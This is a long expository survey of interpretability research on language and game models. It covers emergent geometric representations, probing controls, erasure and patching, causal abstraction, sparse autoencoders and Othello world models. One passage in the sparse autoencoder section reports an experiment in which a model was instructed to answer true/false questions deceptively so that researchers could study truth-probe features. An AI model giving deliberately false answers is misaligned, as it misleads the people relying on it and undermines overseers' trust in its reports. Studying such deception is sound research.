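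The four seasons can illustrate this with a new table in which all the entries between seasons are zero, including each season's entry with itself. The table also has four new words, "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski", whose entries with each other follow the old pattern of 4, 2, 1, 2. Each new word has an entry of 2 with its own season, 1 with the neighbouring seasons and 0 with the opposite one. The three largest eigenvalues are about 10.5, 4 and 4, and the repeated pair again puts the seasons on a circle in calendar order, now with a radius of 0.63.

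Karkada and colleagues did much the same with real counts. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen", which aren't seasonal, were not enough.

### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the argument to other symmetries. A symmetry is a way of exchanging words that leaves the table unchanged, such as replacing each month with the next. Together, these exchanges form a group, and each group has its own set of basic functions (the entries of its irreducible representations). Storan and colleagues prove that if a table has a group's symmetry, the embeddings consist of that group's functions, which for the months are sines and cosines. The text determines only how large each function is, and therefore which come first.

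They tested this on the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. Musicians can turn these chords into one another by shifting the pitch or inverting the notes. A table that treats all such moves as symmetries needs only 19 separate numbers instead of 300, yet it accounted for 82% of the variation in how often chords occurred together. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The theory then predicts that the two leading coordinates form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music teaching. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

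Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found that large language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere, according to their positions in the sky. The basic functions on a sphere are called spherical harmonics. The three non-constant harmonics that vary most slowly are the x, y and z coordinates of a point, so plotting them gives a sphere. The next five vary faster, and the seven after that faster still, so Storan and colleagues predicted additional structure beyond the sphere itself.

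The activations of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, showed this pattern for 188 objects. The first four components mostly matched the slowest harmonics, with one more component than harmonics because the first component largely separates stars from constellations. The next four matched the second group, and the third group followed. Five of the seven models examined had the same order. The representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true positions, compared with 0.12 after shuffling the objects. For the second group, the figures were 0.73 and 0.17.

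The evidence that text contains the required statistics is weaker. Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books and kept four in which objects close together in the sky also tended to occur together in the text. Embeddings made from these four had a similarity of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. Because the books were chosen for having the pattern, this shows only that some writing has it. A sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large had almost none of it, mainly because the names of stars and constellations usually meant something else there. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text like the four books would have produced a sphere as sharp as the one in Mistral, and Storan and colleagues think the model could well have been trained on that much. However, their theorems cover word embeddings and don't guarantee the match with a large language model, which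 is an empirical finding.

### Between the points

The theory predicts where the representations of words lie, but the points between them on the curve may not mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on the circle of weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. If the circle were a continuous scale, a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday might stand for midnight. But moving a weekday's representation halfway to the next day's changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction that separates early from late times changed the prediction by one to two hours.

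Prompts that left the day uncertain between two weekdays moved the representation towards the centre of the circle but kept it on the line to one of the two days, so they did not fill the gaps either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring, and note that this may be partly because there are only seven weekdays. When Karkada and colleagues treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates traced out the predicted curves much more densely.

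### Structure that appears and fades

Training can also erase similarities between the representations of different classes. If an image classifier keeps training long after it gets every training image right, all images of one class converge on a single point in its last layer, and the points for different classes move to equal distances from one another. Researchers call this neural collapse. Cars end up as far from trucks as from dogs, because a one-hot label, which gives the right class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, contains no information about which classes are alike.

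Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis point out in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) that language models should face the same problem. Different contexts can share continuations, which draws their representations together, but a long context almost never occurs twice in the training data, so the model sees it with a single next token, effectively a one-hot label. Theory then predicts that contexts with different next tokens end up equally far apart, whatever they mean. Yet language models clearly represent meaning, for example that "Mary broke the" calls for something rigid and inanimate.

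To study the conflict, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 examples combined a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The correct label for "768, dark red, small circle" was "red circle". Each of the eight labels was a single symbol to the network, so "red circle" had no more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

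After 30 passes through the data, the largest network had nonetheless grouped the examples by shared colour and shape. After 10,000 passes, the grouping had weakened and the representations had moved towards equal spacing. The same happened in a language where the subject and verb classes determined the object. It also happened in a language with nested phrases, although there the grouping came later and some of it survived. Larger networks generally showed both phases more clearly, so a shortage of space can't explain the early grouping.

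A simpler model shows why the grouping comes first. It represents an example by adding its tokens' vectors and scaling the sum to length 1. "Dark red" and "light red" both occur with all four red labels, so the first step of gradient descent moves their vectors in similar directions. Every red example includes one of these vectors, so the red examples move together even when their labels differ. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for the first step, under some conditions on the starting weights. They also prove that the labels end up equally spaced if training reaches the lowest possible loss. Without the scaling, the grouping by meaning remains.

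The early grouping is favoured but not required, because the solution with the lowest loss lacks it. It is uncertain how far this applies to real language models, which rarely make many passes over the same text and so may never reach the later phase. The first few words of a document also recur with different continuations, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether these short contexts explain much of how models organise meaning.

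### Learning to parse from local correlations

Grammar is harder to explain by counting pairs of words, because it depends on how words group into phrases. In "the complex houses", for instance, "houses" can be a noun or a verb, and the two readings group the words differently. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) proposes a way to learn such groupings from correlations between neighbouring words.

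The sentences are generated from random grammars. A hidden symbol at the top expands into two or three symbols on the level below, and each of these expands in turn, down to the words at the bottom level. The network has to predict the top symbol from the words alone, without being given the rules or the boundaries between phrases.

All the word pairs that a given hidden symbol can produce have the same pattern of correlations with the top symbol, because the choice among them depends on nothing else in the tree. A learner can therefore measure how each neighbouring pair correlates with the top symbol, discard the weakly correlated pairs, which mostly straddle two phrases, and group the rest by their pattern. Each group corresponds to one hidden symbol. For triples, the learner must first correct the correlations, because a triple may correlate with the top symbol only through a pair inside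 it. The learner then treats the hidden symbols as new words and repeats the procedure one level up.

This gives a prediction for how many training sentences a network needs. If expansions into two and three symbols are equally likely, the number grows in proportion to

v · m₃ · (8m₂)^(L−1)

where v is the number of symbols on each level, m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-part and three-part rules per symbol, and L is the number of levels. In one family of grammars, this means that doubling v multiplies the required data by 32. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words with the same small filters throughout the sentence, matched that prediction. Transformers matched the prediction for another family, where doubling v multiplies the data by four.

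The agreement suggests that the networks exploit these correlations, but Parley and colleagues analyse their own algorithm and don't prove that gradient descent follows it. Their networks also learned from labels for the top symbol rather than from next tokens. They expect a similar process in next-token prediction, driven by correlations between the last word and groups of words further back. Earlier work had found such a process for grammars whose trees all have the same shape.

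### Undesigned but predictable

Nobody designed the circle that the months form in learned representations, but it can be predicted from a table of word counts without training a network. That is a good reason not to call it accidental. Chance would not explain why the months appear in calendar order, let alone why the same order appears in both word embeddings and a transformer.

The exact shape also depends on the learning process. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. Stretching the first set in one direction and shrinking the second to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged, as with a transformer's final vector and output matrix, so an ellipse would work as well as a circle. Karkada and colleagues get a circle by assuming a particular kind of random start, from which gradient descent keeps the two sets balanced. The counts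 therefore explain why the months are in order, but training from this kind of start favours a circle over an ellipse.

A pattern that follows from the data may also be of little use to the network. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. In every model, the vectors contained waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The frequencies of the numbers in the training text contained the same waves, presumably because writers favour round numbers. With a model trained on the original text, a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector, scoring 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100. When Fu and colleagues replaced each number in the text with a random one drawn from the same frequencies, the waves remained but the probe could no longer read the digit. The probe also stayed at chance on an LSTM,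 an older kind of recurrent network, trained on the original text, even though the LSTM learned a stronger ten-number wave than a transformer did. The frequencies were therefore enough to produce the waves, but the probe could read the last digit only when the model also had informative contexts and a suitable architecture.

Some geometry appears even without statistical regularities of this kind. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained sequence models to memorise isolated facts about which items go together. The models arranged the items geometrically, even though a plain list of associations would have been just as compact and easier to find. The usual explanations, that training prefers short or easily reached solutions, therefore don't account for the geometry.

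## Tests of whether a network uses what can be read from it

Word statistics can explain why a model arranges the months in a circle, but they don't show whether the model uses the circle. Researchers have a series of increasingly demanding tests for whether a network uses a feature.

A simple sum can illustrate all of these tests. A language model completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91. People who do this on paper add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. The model may do the same, or it may reach 91 in some other way. The feature to test is the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets more than 99% of such sums right.

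### Probing for the carry

The simplest test is to train a linear probe to predict whether a sum involves a carry from the model's activations at the last token. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so always answering "no carry" would be right 55% of the time. If the probe gets 99% of new sums right, the activations contain enough information to determine the carry.

Even if a linear probe can read the carry from a model's activations, the model may never have computed it. The probe can compute the carry itself by weighting each digit by its value and checking whether the total exceeds 9, so it would succeed on any activations that represent both digits linearly.

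A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the model might store the carry at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Random labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. They trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so the probe had to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

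| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced that accuracy and made the random tags much harder to memorise.

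Hewitt and Liang also put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe read the real tags from it with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. They argue that the untrained network makes it easy to identify each word, which helps the probe because most words usually have the same tag wherever they appear. The trained layer makes words harder to identify, so the probe must rely more on what the layer has learned about grammar.

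For the carry, the random-label control would assign an arbitrary label to each pair of ones digits. A linear probe that adds the digits would pass this control, because it has only one weight for each possible digit in each position, too few to memorise labels for 100 pairs. But it would predict the carry just as well from an untrained network that passed the digits along. Here, only the comparison with an untrained network would show that the probe was doing the addition.

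Selectivity has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a probe that purely memorises would do best on the random-tag task, and that the task removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" may be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the researchers probed a random network instead of a trained one. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the answer to doubts about high probe accuracy.

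If a probe passes both controls, training has probably made the information easier to read. Whether later layers read it is a separate matter.

### Removing the carry

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the idea of erasing a property from a network's representations and measuring how its predictions change. For the carry, one could find the direction v, of length 1, along which sums with and without a carry differ on average. One then removes the part of each activation vector h that lies along v:

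h ← h − (h · v)v

If the model relies on this direction, it should start getting tens digits wrong.

Any removal does some damage, so researchers compare that damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased detailed part-of-speech information from BERT, another early language model, which had predicted words with 94.1% accuracy. A popular older method removed 765 directions and cut accuracy to 14.6%. But removing 765 random directions cut it to 4.9%, so the first drop was not evidence that BERT used parts of speech.

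A more precise method, which uses the average activation for each tag, removed only 45 directions. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct tags back to the network, accuracy rose to 96.8%, which suggests the missing tags had caused most of the drop.

Removal is even more informative when it harms one ability and spares another. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images. They removed the direction that separates its representations of text from those of images, then tested it on text-only problems. Accuracy on navigation problems fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect.

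The same researchers also tested two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which have separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Probes could read spatial information in the understanding pathway, but removing directions there never selectively harmed spatial reasoning, so the researchers could not show that the models used this information. Removing a single direction in the generation pathway did selectively harm spatial reasoning.

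If removing the carry direction leaves the sums correct, the model may not use that direction. Alternatively, it may have a second copy of the carry elsewhere, or later layers may make up for the loss. If the sums go wrong, the model needs something in that direction, but it may not use it as a carry.

### Replacing the carry

Replacing part of the activations allows a more specific prediction. Researchers can run the model on 18 + 11, which has no carry, and copy the part of the activations that supposedly represents the carry into the run on 27 + 64. If the model uses that part as people use a carry, its answer should change from 91 to 81. Random damage would rarely produce exactly this mistake. Li and colleagues used the same logic when they changed a disc's colour in the Othello network's representation of the board.

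Activation patching, which copies activations from one run to another, can give very different results from probing. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both methods on a 12-layer vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and takes its answer from an additional "classification" token. They trained the model to count between one and ten black shapes, which it eventually did without error.

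They then took an image of a square and a rectangle, and a copy with the rectangle erased. The model answered 2 for the first and 1 for the second. When they copied the square's token from the two-shape run into the one-shape run at a middle layer, the answer changed from 1 to 2, although the square was the same in both images. Copying in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. The square's token must therefore have carried something about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes recovered the count poorly from such tokens in the middle layers.

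In the final layers, the probes read the count from these tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer affected the answer. Probes could also read the count from the classification token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in layers near the end.

| Token and layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
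|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape, final | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Classification, middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| Classification, final | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern. This is partly because the model uses only the classification token after the last layer, so counts stored elsewhere at that point cannot affect the answer. For the middle layers, they suggest that later layers write new information into the classification token, which would override what they had copied there.

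The middle-layer tokens that affected the answer did not hold a simple count either. Copying the rectangle's token from an image of three shapes into an image with only the rectangle raised the answer to 2, not 3. A patch replaces everything in a token, so a changed answer shows that something in the token mattered but not what. When a patch has no effect, other tokens may hold the same information.

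### Matching a whole algorithm

The most ambitious test compares the network with a complete algorithm. An algorithm for addition might add the ones digits, derive the carry from their total, and add the carry to the tens digits. Researchers replace a value computed for one sum with the corresponding value from another, both in the algorithm and in the matching part of the network. In the earlier example of 27 + 64, replacing only the carry with the one from 18 + 11 should give 81. Replacing the total of the ones digits should give 89, because the total changes from 11 to 9, which removes the carry. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If they always agree, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

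The carry may not correspond to particular neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search looks for directions in the network's activations instead. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the method as rotating the activations of both runs, swapping some of the rotated coordinates, and rotating back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. If no rotation works, the algorithm may be wrong, or the network may represent the algorithm's variables in a form that rotations can't isolate.

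That second possibility is a reason to allow more flexible maps than rotations. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof chiefly assumes that different inputs never produce identical activations and that the activations at every layer can be set to produce any answer. An unlimited map can then do the algorithm's computation itself, as an overly powerful probe can. It can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and output activations that lead the network to that answer.

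Sutter, Minder and colleagues also showed this in practice. In one task, a story introduces Juana and Kristi, and the model must complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With flexible maps, the researchers reached 100% accuracy on this test in Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in fully trained models, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's accuracy on the task. Allowing only linear maps therefore avoids matching the algorithm to a model that can't do the task, but it assumes that the network represents its variables linearly, which the test can't establish.

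Even linear maps can produce a false match. Suppose a toy network's activations contain two numbers. The first, c, is 1 if there is a carry and −1 if not, but no later layer reads it. The second, t, is normally 0. If it fell below −1, later layers would subtract 10 from the answer, and if it rose above 1, they would add 10. Now describe these activations with two new coordinates:

u = c and w = t − c

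Therefore t = u + w. For 27 + 64, u is 1 and w is −1. If we replace u with −1, its value for 18 + 11, and keep w, t becomes −2 and the answer falls from 91 to 81. The reverse swap makes t equal to 2 and adds 10 to the answer. Swapping u between two sums with the same carry changes nothing. The coordinate u passes every test of the carry, although the network never uses c.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a false match a parasite feature, and they found one in Llama. Rotations alone had failed to isolate the carry, but adding a linear map on two coordinates let them control the tens digit. Within those two coordinates, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10, much as in the toy network. Removing both coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also link the carry to changes in the answer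 other than 10. In another model, they made the number of a verb depend on the gender of its subject, as if "the woman" took "are".

Llama may still use those two coordinates despite the small drop in accuracy, since later layers might compensate for their removal. It may also compute the carry elsewhere, or not compute one at all. The result does show that successful replacement and successful removal are separate pieces of evidence.

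Researchers still disagree about how to recognise a false match. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues warned of "illusions" that rely on directions which later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may also lie partly along such directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead ask whether the two linked directions are related, but they admit that such a relation is hard to define in general.

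### Sparse autoencoders

All these tests start with a feature that somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without a list. It rests on the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, with only a few active at a time. The autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

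x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

In the standard version, training minimises

(squared error of the approximation) + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The second term pushes most weights to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers then look at the passages where a direction has a large weight and try to describe what those passages have in common.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare what a probe reads with what a model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether statements, such as claims about cities, were true. They then ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the weights of an existing truth probe, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, and the overall rank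 correlation was 0.10.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap between the first two groups was narrower, at 12.2% and 8.5%.

Removing the probe's whole direction nonetheless changed 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something the model used. The probe's weights were a poor guide to which features were responsible because they don't reflect how active each feature is. Removing sixteen features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their activity changed 17.6% of answers. These results come mainly from one layer of one model.

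Features found by sparse autoencoders also need controls. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description helped to identify text that activated it. Features from random transformers often scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. When every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

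A random transformer still preserves information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to a single word, and these are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The standard score did not capture this effect of training.

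Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept its directions close to random starting points. On activations from trained language models, these autoencoders scored nearly as well as normal ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better for editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). However, the version that stayed close to its starting points could still learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 to something learned.

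Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore approximate a network's activations well without finding the features that produced them.

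### Use does not settle origin

If a carry feature passes all five tests and is not a parasite, the network uses a carry to add, but the feature could still have any of the four origins. An engineer could have set the weights by hand, as Rick Goldstein did for Elman's bit stream, and every test would give the same result. It may also be that no network of that size could add accurately without a carry, or that training favours this method over others that work as well.

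The feature could have arisen by chance. Random weights in an early layer might separate sums with a carry from those without, and training might then adjust only the later layers to use the difference. Removing the feature would ruin the network's addition, and replacing it would change the tens digit as predicted, even though the feature existed before training. Networks can use random structure in this way. Heap and colleagues cite Zhong and Andreas, who trained only the embeddings of transformers, left all the other weights random, and found that the models still learned surprising algorithmic abilities.

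## Experiments with games and processes whose hidden state is known

For board games and artificial random processes, unlike ordinary text, researchers know the hidden state at every step and can often calculate the best possible prediction. They can therefore test whether a network represents the hidden state and whether it had to do so to predict well.

### Othello as a prediction task

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

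Li and colleagues use letters for the rows and numbers for the columns. Black starts on D4 and E5, and white on D5 and E4. If black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black:

| | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | empty | black | empty |
| D | black | black | empty |
| E | white | black | empty |

White can now play C4, C6 or E6, each of which traps one black disc against E4. But the network's only input at this point is the token for C5, which doesn't include the starting position or the fact that D5 has changed colour.

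Li and colleagues trained networks on two sets of games: about 140,000 championship games and 20 million games of random legal moves. Random games contain no strategy, so a network reaches the lowest loss by spreading its probability evenly over the legal moves, which requires it to work out which moves are legal.

The network trained on random games gave an illegal move the highest probability only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one. Memorised games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games, a network trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen. (It may have met some of the same positions, since different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.)

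### Reading and changing the board

The probes had to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their lowest error rates in any layer were:

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Probe with one hidden layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The probe's hidden layer barely helped on the untrained network, so the probe's greater power doesn't by itself explain the fall to 1.7%. Training had made the board much easier to recover.

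Li and colleagues changed the represented board by using gradient descent to adjust the network's activations, rather than its weights as in training. They repeated the change in each later layer, because those layers otherwise brought back information about the original board.

Suppose they turned D5 white again in the position above. White could no longer play C6, but B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. If the network's predictions stayed the same, they would include one illegal move and omit three legal ones, for a total of four errors.

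Li and colleagues counted errors in this way for 1,000 altered positions that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that can't. The altered position in the example can't arise, because every real move changes the colour of at least one disc. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 for the possible positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the impossible ones. The network could not have seen the impossible positions in training, so its predictions of legal moves for them had to come from the altered representation.

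The same method measured how much each disc contributed to a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the discs that made the move legal were almost the only ones that mattered. Many other discs also mattered in the network trained on championship games, where predicting an expert's move takes more than knowing the rules.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes had failed only because they were trained to label squares as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with at most 75% for the black and white probes.

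A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black if m × p is 1 and white if it is −1. A linear probe that has access to m and p can only compute a weighted sum:

am + bp + c

This sum must be positive for black discs, which occur when m and p are both 1 or both −1. Adding those two cases gives 2c, so c must be positive. The sum must be negative for white discs, which occur when m and p differ. Those two cases also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product of m and p.

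The new labels also made it simpler to change the model's internal board. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes can read the board even from a single-layer transformer.

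Good prediction requires information about the discs. On present evidence, it favours storing that information in this format but does not require it. The labels "mine" and "yours" help because the rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that uses these labels can apply the same computation on every turn. Nanda and colleagues suggest that linear features may be common because matrix multiplication lets each neuron easily pick out the relevant ones, but they leave a full explanation open.

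### A board computed from many local rules

A person following an Othello game would update the board after every move. Each update depends on the one before, so a transformer working this way would need as many layers as there are moves, as Nanda and colleagues point out. An eight-layer transformer can't do this for 60 moves, so it has to work out the effects of many moves in parallel.

The network can easily find the empty squares, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Attention heads in the first layer collect the earlier moves, and a linear probe applied immediately afterwards can tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. But the colour of an occupied square can change many times, and some researchers suspect that the network computes it with many rules that each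 apply to particular squares and are right most of the time.

One such rule might treat D5 as black if black has just played C5 and both D5 and E5 are occupied. The rule is right after the opening move, but it can fail later if E5 is white. Other rules would then have to correct it.

Some evidence suggests that the network contains local rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work that found a neuron that updates the represented colours of discs when a move captures them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) approximated individual neurons with decision trees based on the board state. According to Cao and colleagues, the neurons that detected trapped discs were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

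The network doesn't always need the whole board to predict legal moves. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. But changing the represented board in these late positions also changed the predicted moves, leaving 0.112 errors on average instead of 1.988. The network may therefore have several ways of finding legal moves.

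This objection weakens the claim that the network has a world model, if a world model must include rules as well as states. A collection of local rules may fail in rare positions where a general rule would not. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. (The 0.01% figure from Li and colleagues counts only the most likely move.) Imperfect local rules could explain this, but other weaknesses could too.

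The evidence that the network represents the board and uses it holds despite this objection, because the interventions changed the predicted moves as expected, regardless of how the network had computed the board. A long list of local rules also does not exclude a general one. A program that checked every line on the board at once would also look like many separate checks to someone who examined only its parts.

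### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard tested whether these findings depended on one small network. Their seven models included versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. When they trained the models from scratch on 2,000 random games, the models' top-choice move was illegal between 36% and 74% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% with the full set of games. Earlier training on language usually made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had few games to train on.

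Predicting two moves in a row was harder. Models without language training had error rates of 2.8% to 5.5% when trained on the full set of random games, and 22% to 28% when trained on the championship games.

Yuan and Søgaard also doubted that probes alone could show that a network has a world model, partly because probes don't show how a representation is arranged as a whole. So they looked for a linear map that aligned one model's representations with another's. After alignment, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 across pairs of models and methods.

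These similarities are weaker evidence that the models share a representation of the board than they seem. They come from models that were trained on only 20,000 games and still often chose illegal moves. Alignment can also make unrelated representations look similar, so the figures need a baseline.

### Several sets of rules in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, provide such a baseline, and they also changed the rules of the game. They trained eight-layer transformers on ordinary Othello, called Classic, and on three variants:

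- In NoMidFlip, a move that traps three or more discs in a line changes the colour of only the two at the ends.
- In DelFlank, players may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear.
- Iago has the rules of Classic, but each token stands for a different square.

Some networks learned one game, and others learned an equal mixture of two. Every network scored above 0.98 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

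In the networks trained on two games, the researchers fitted separate linear probes for each game and compared their directions. The directions for Classic and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Classic and DelFlank the similarity was 0.67, but rotating one set of directions to match the other raised it above 0.90 in most layers. Rotating random directions in the same way gave 0.68. Classic's board directions could change the predicted moves in DelFlank almost as effectively as DelFlank's own.

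The result was even clearer for Iago, whose directions had a similarity of only 0.03 with those of Classic before rotation but 0.98 afterwards. Chawla and colleagues then gave the network a Classic game and applied a single rotation to its residual stream. Doing this at any layer except the last produced nearly perfect predictions for the corresponding game of Iago. The network had learned much the same representation of the board for both games, although the games matched tokens to squares differently.

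The network could predict both games well with a separate board for each. Two such boards, with two directions for each of 64 squares, would take up only 256 of its 512 dimensions. Their sharing of one board is therefore better explained as something training favours.

Where the games conflict, the network does have to tell them apart. When a sequence of moves is legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but leads to different boards, the best prediction is an average of the predictions for the two games, weighted by how likely each game is. Suppose the games are equally likely, Classic allows four moves and NoMidFlip allows five, and three of these moves are legal in both. Each shared move should get a probability of ½ × ¼ + ½ × ⅕ = 0.225. The move that only Classic allows should get 0.125, and the two that only NoMidFlip allows should get 0.1 each.

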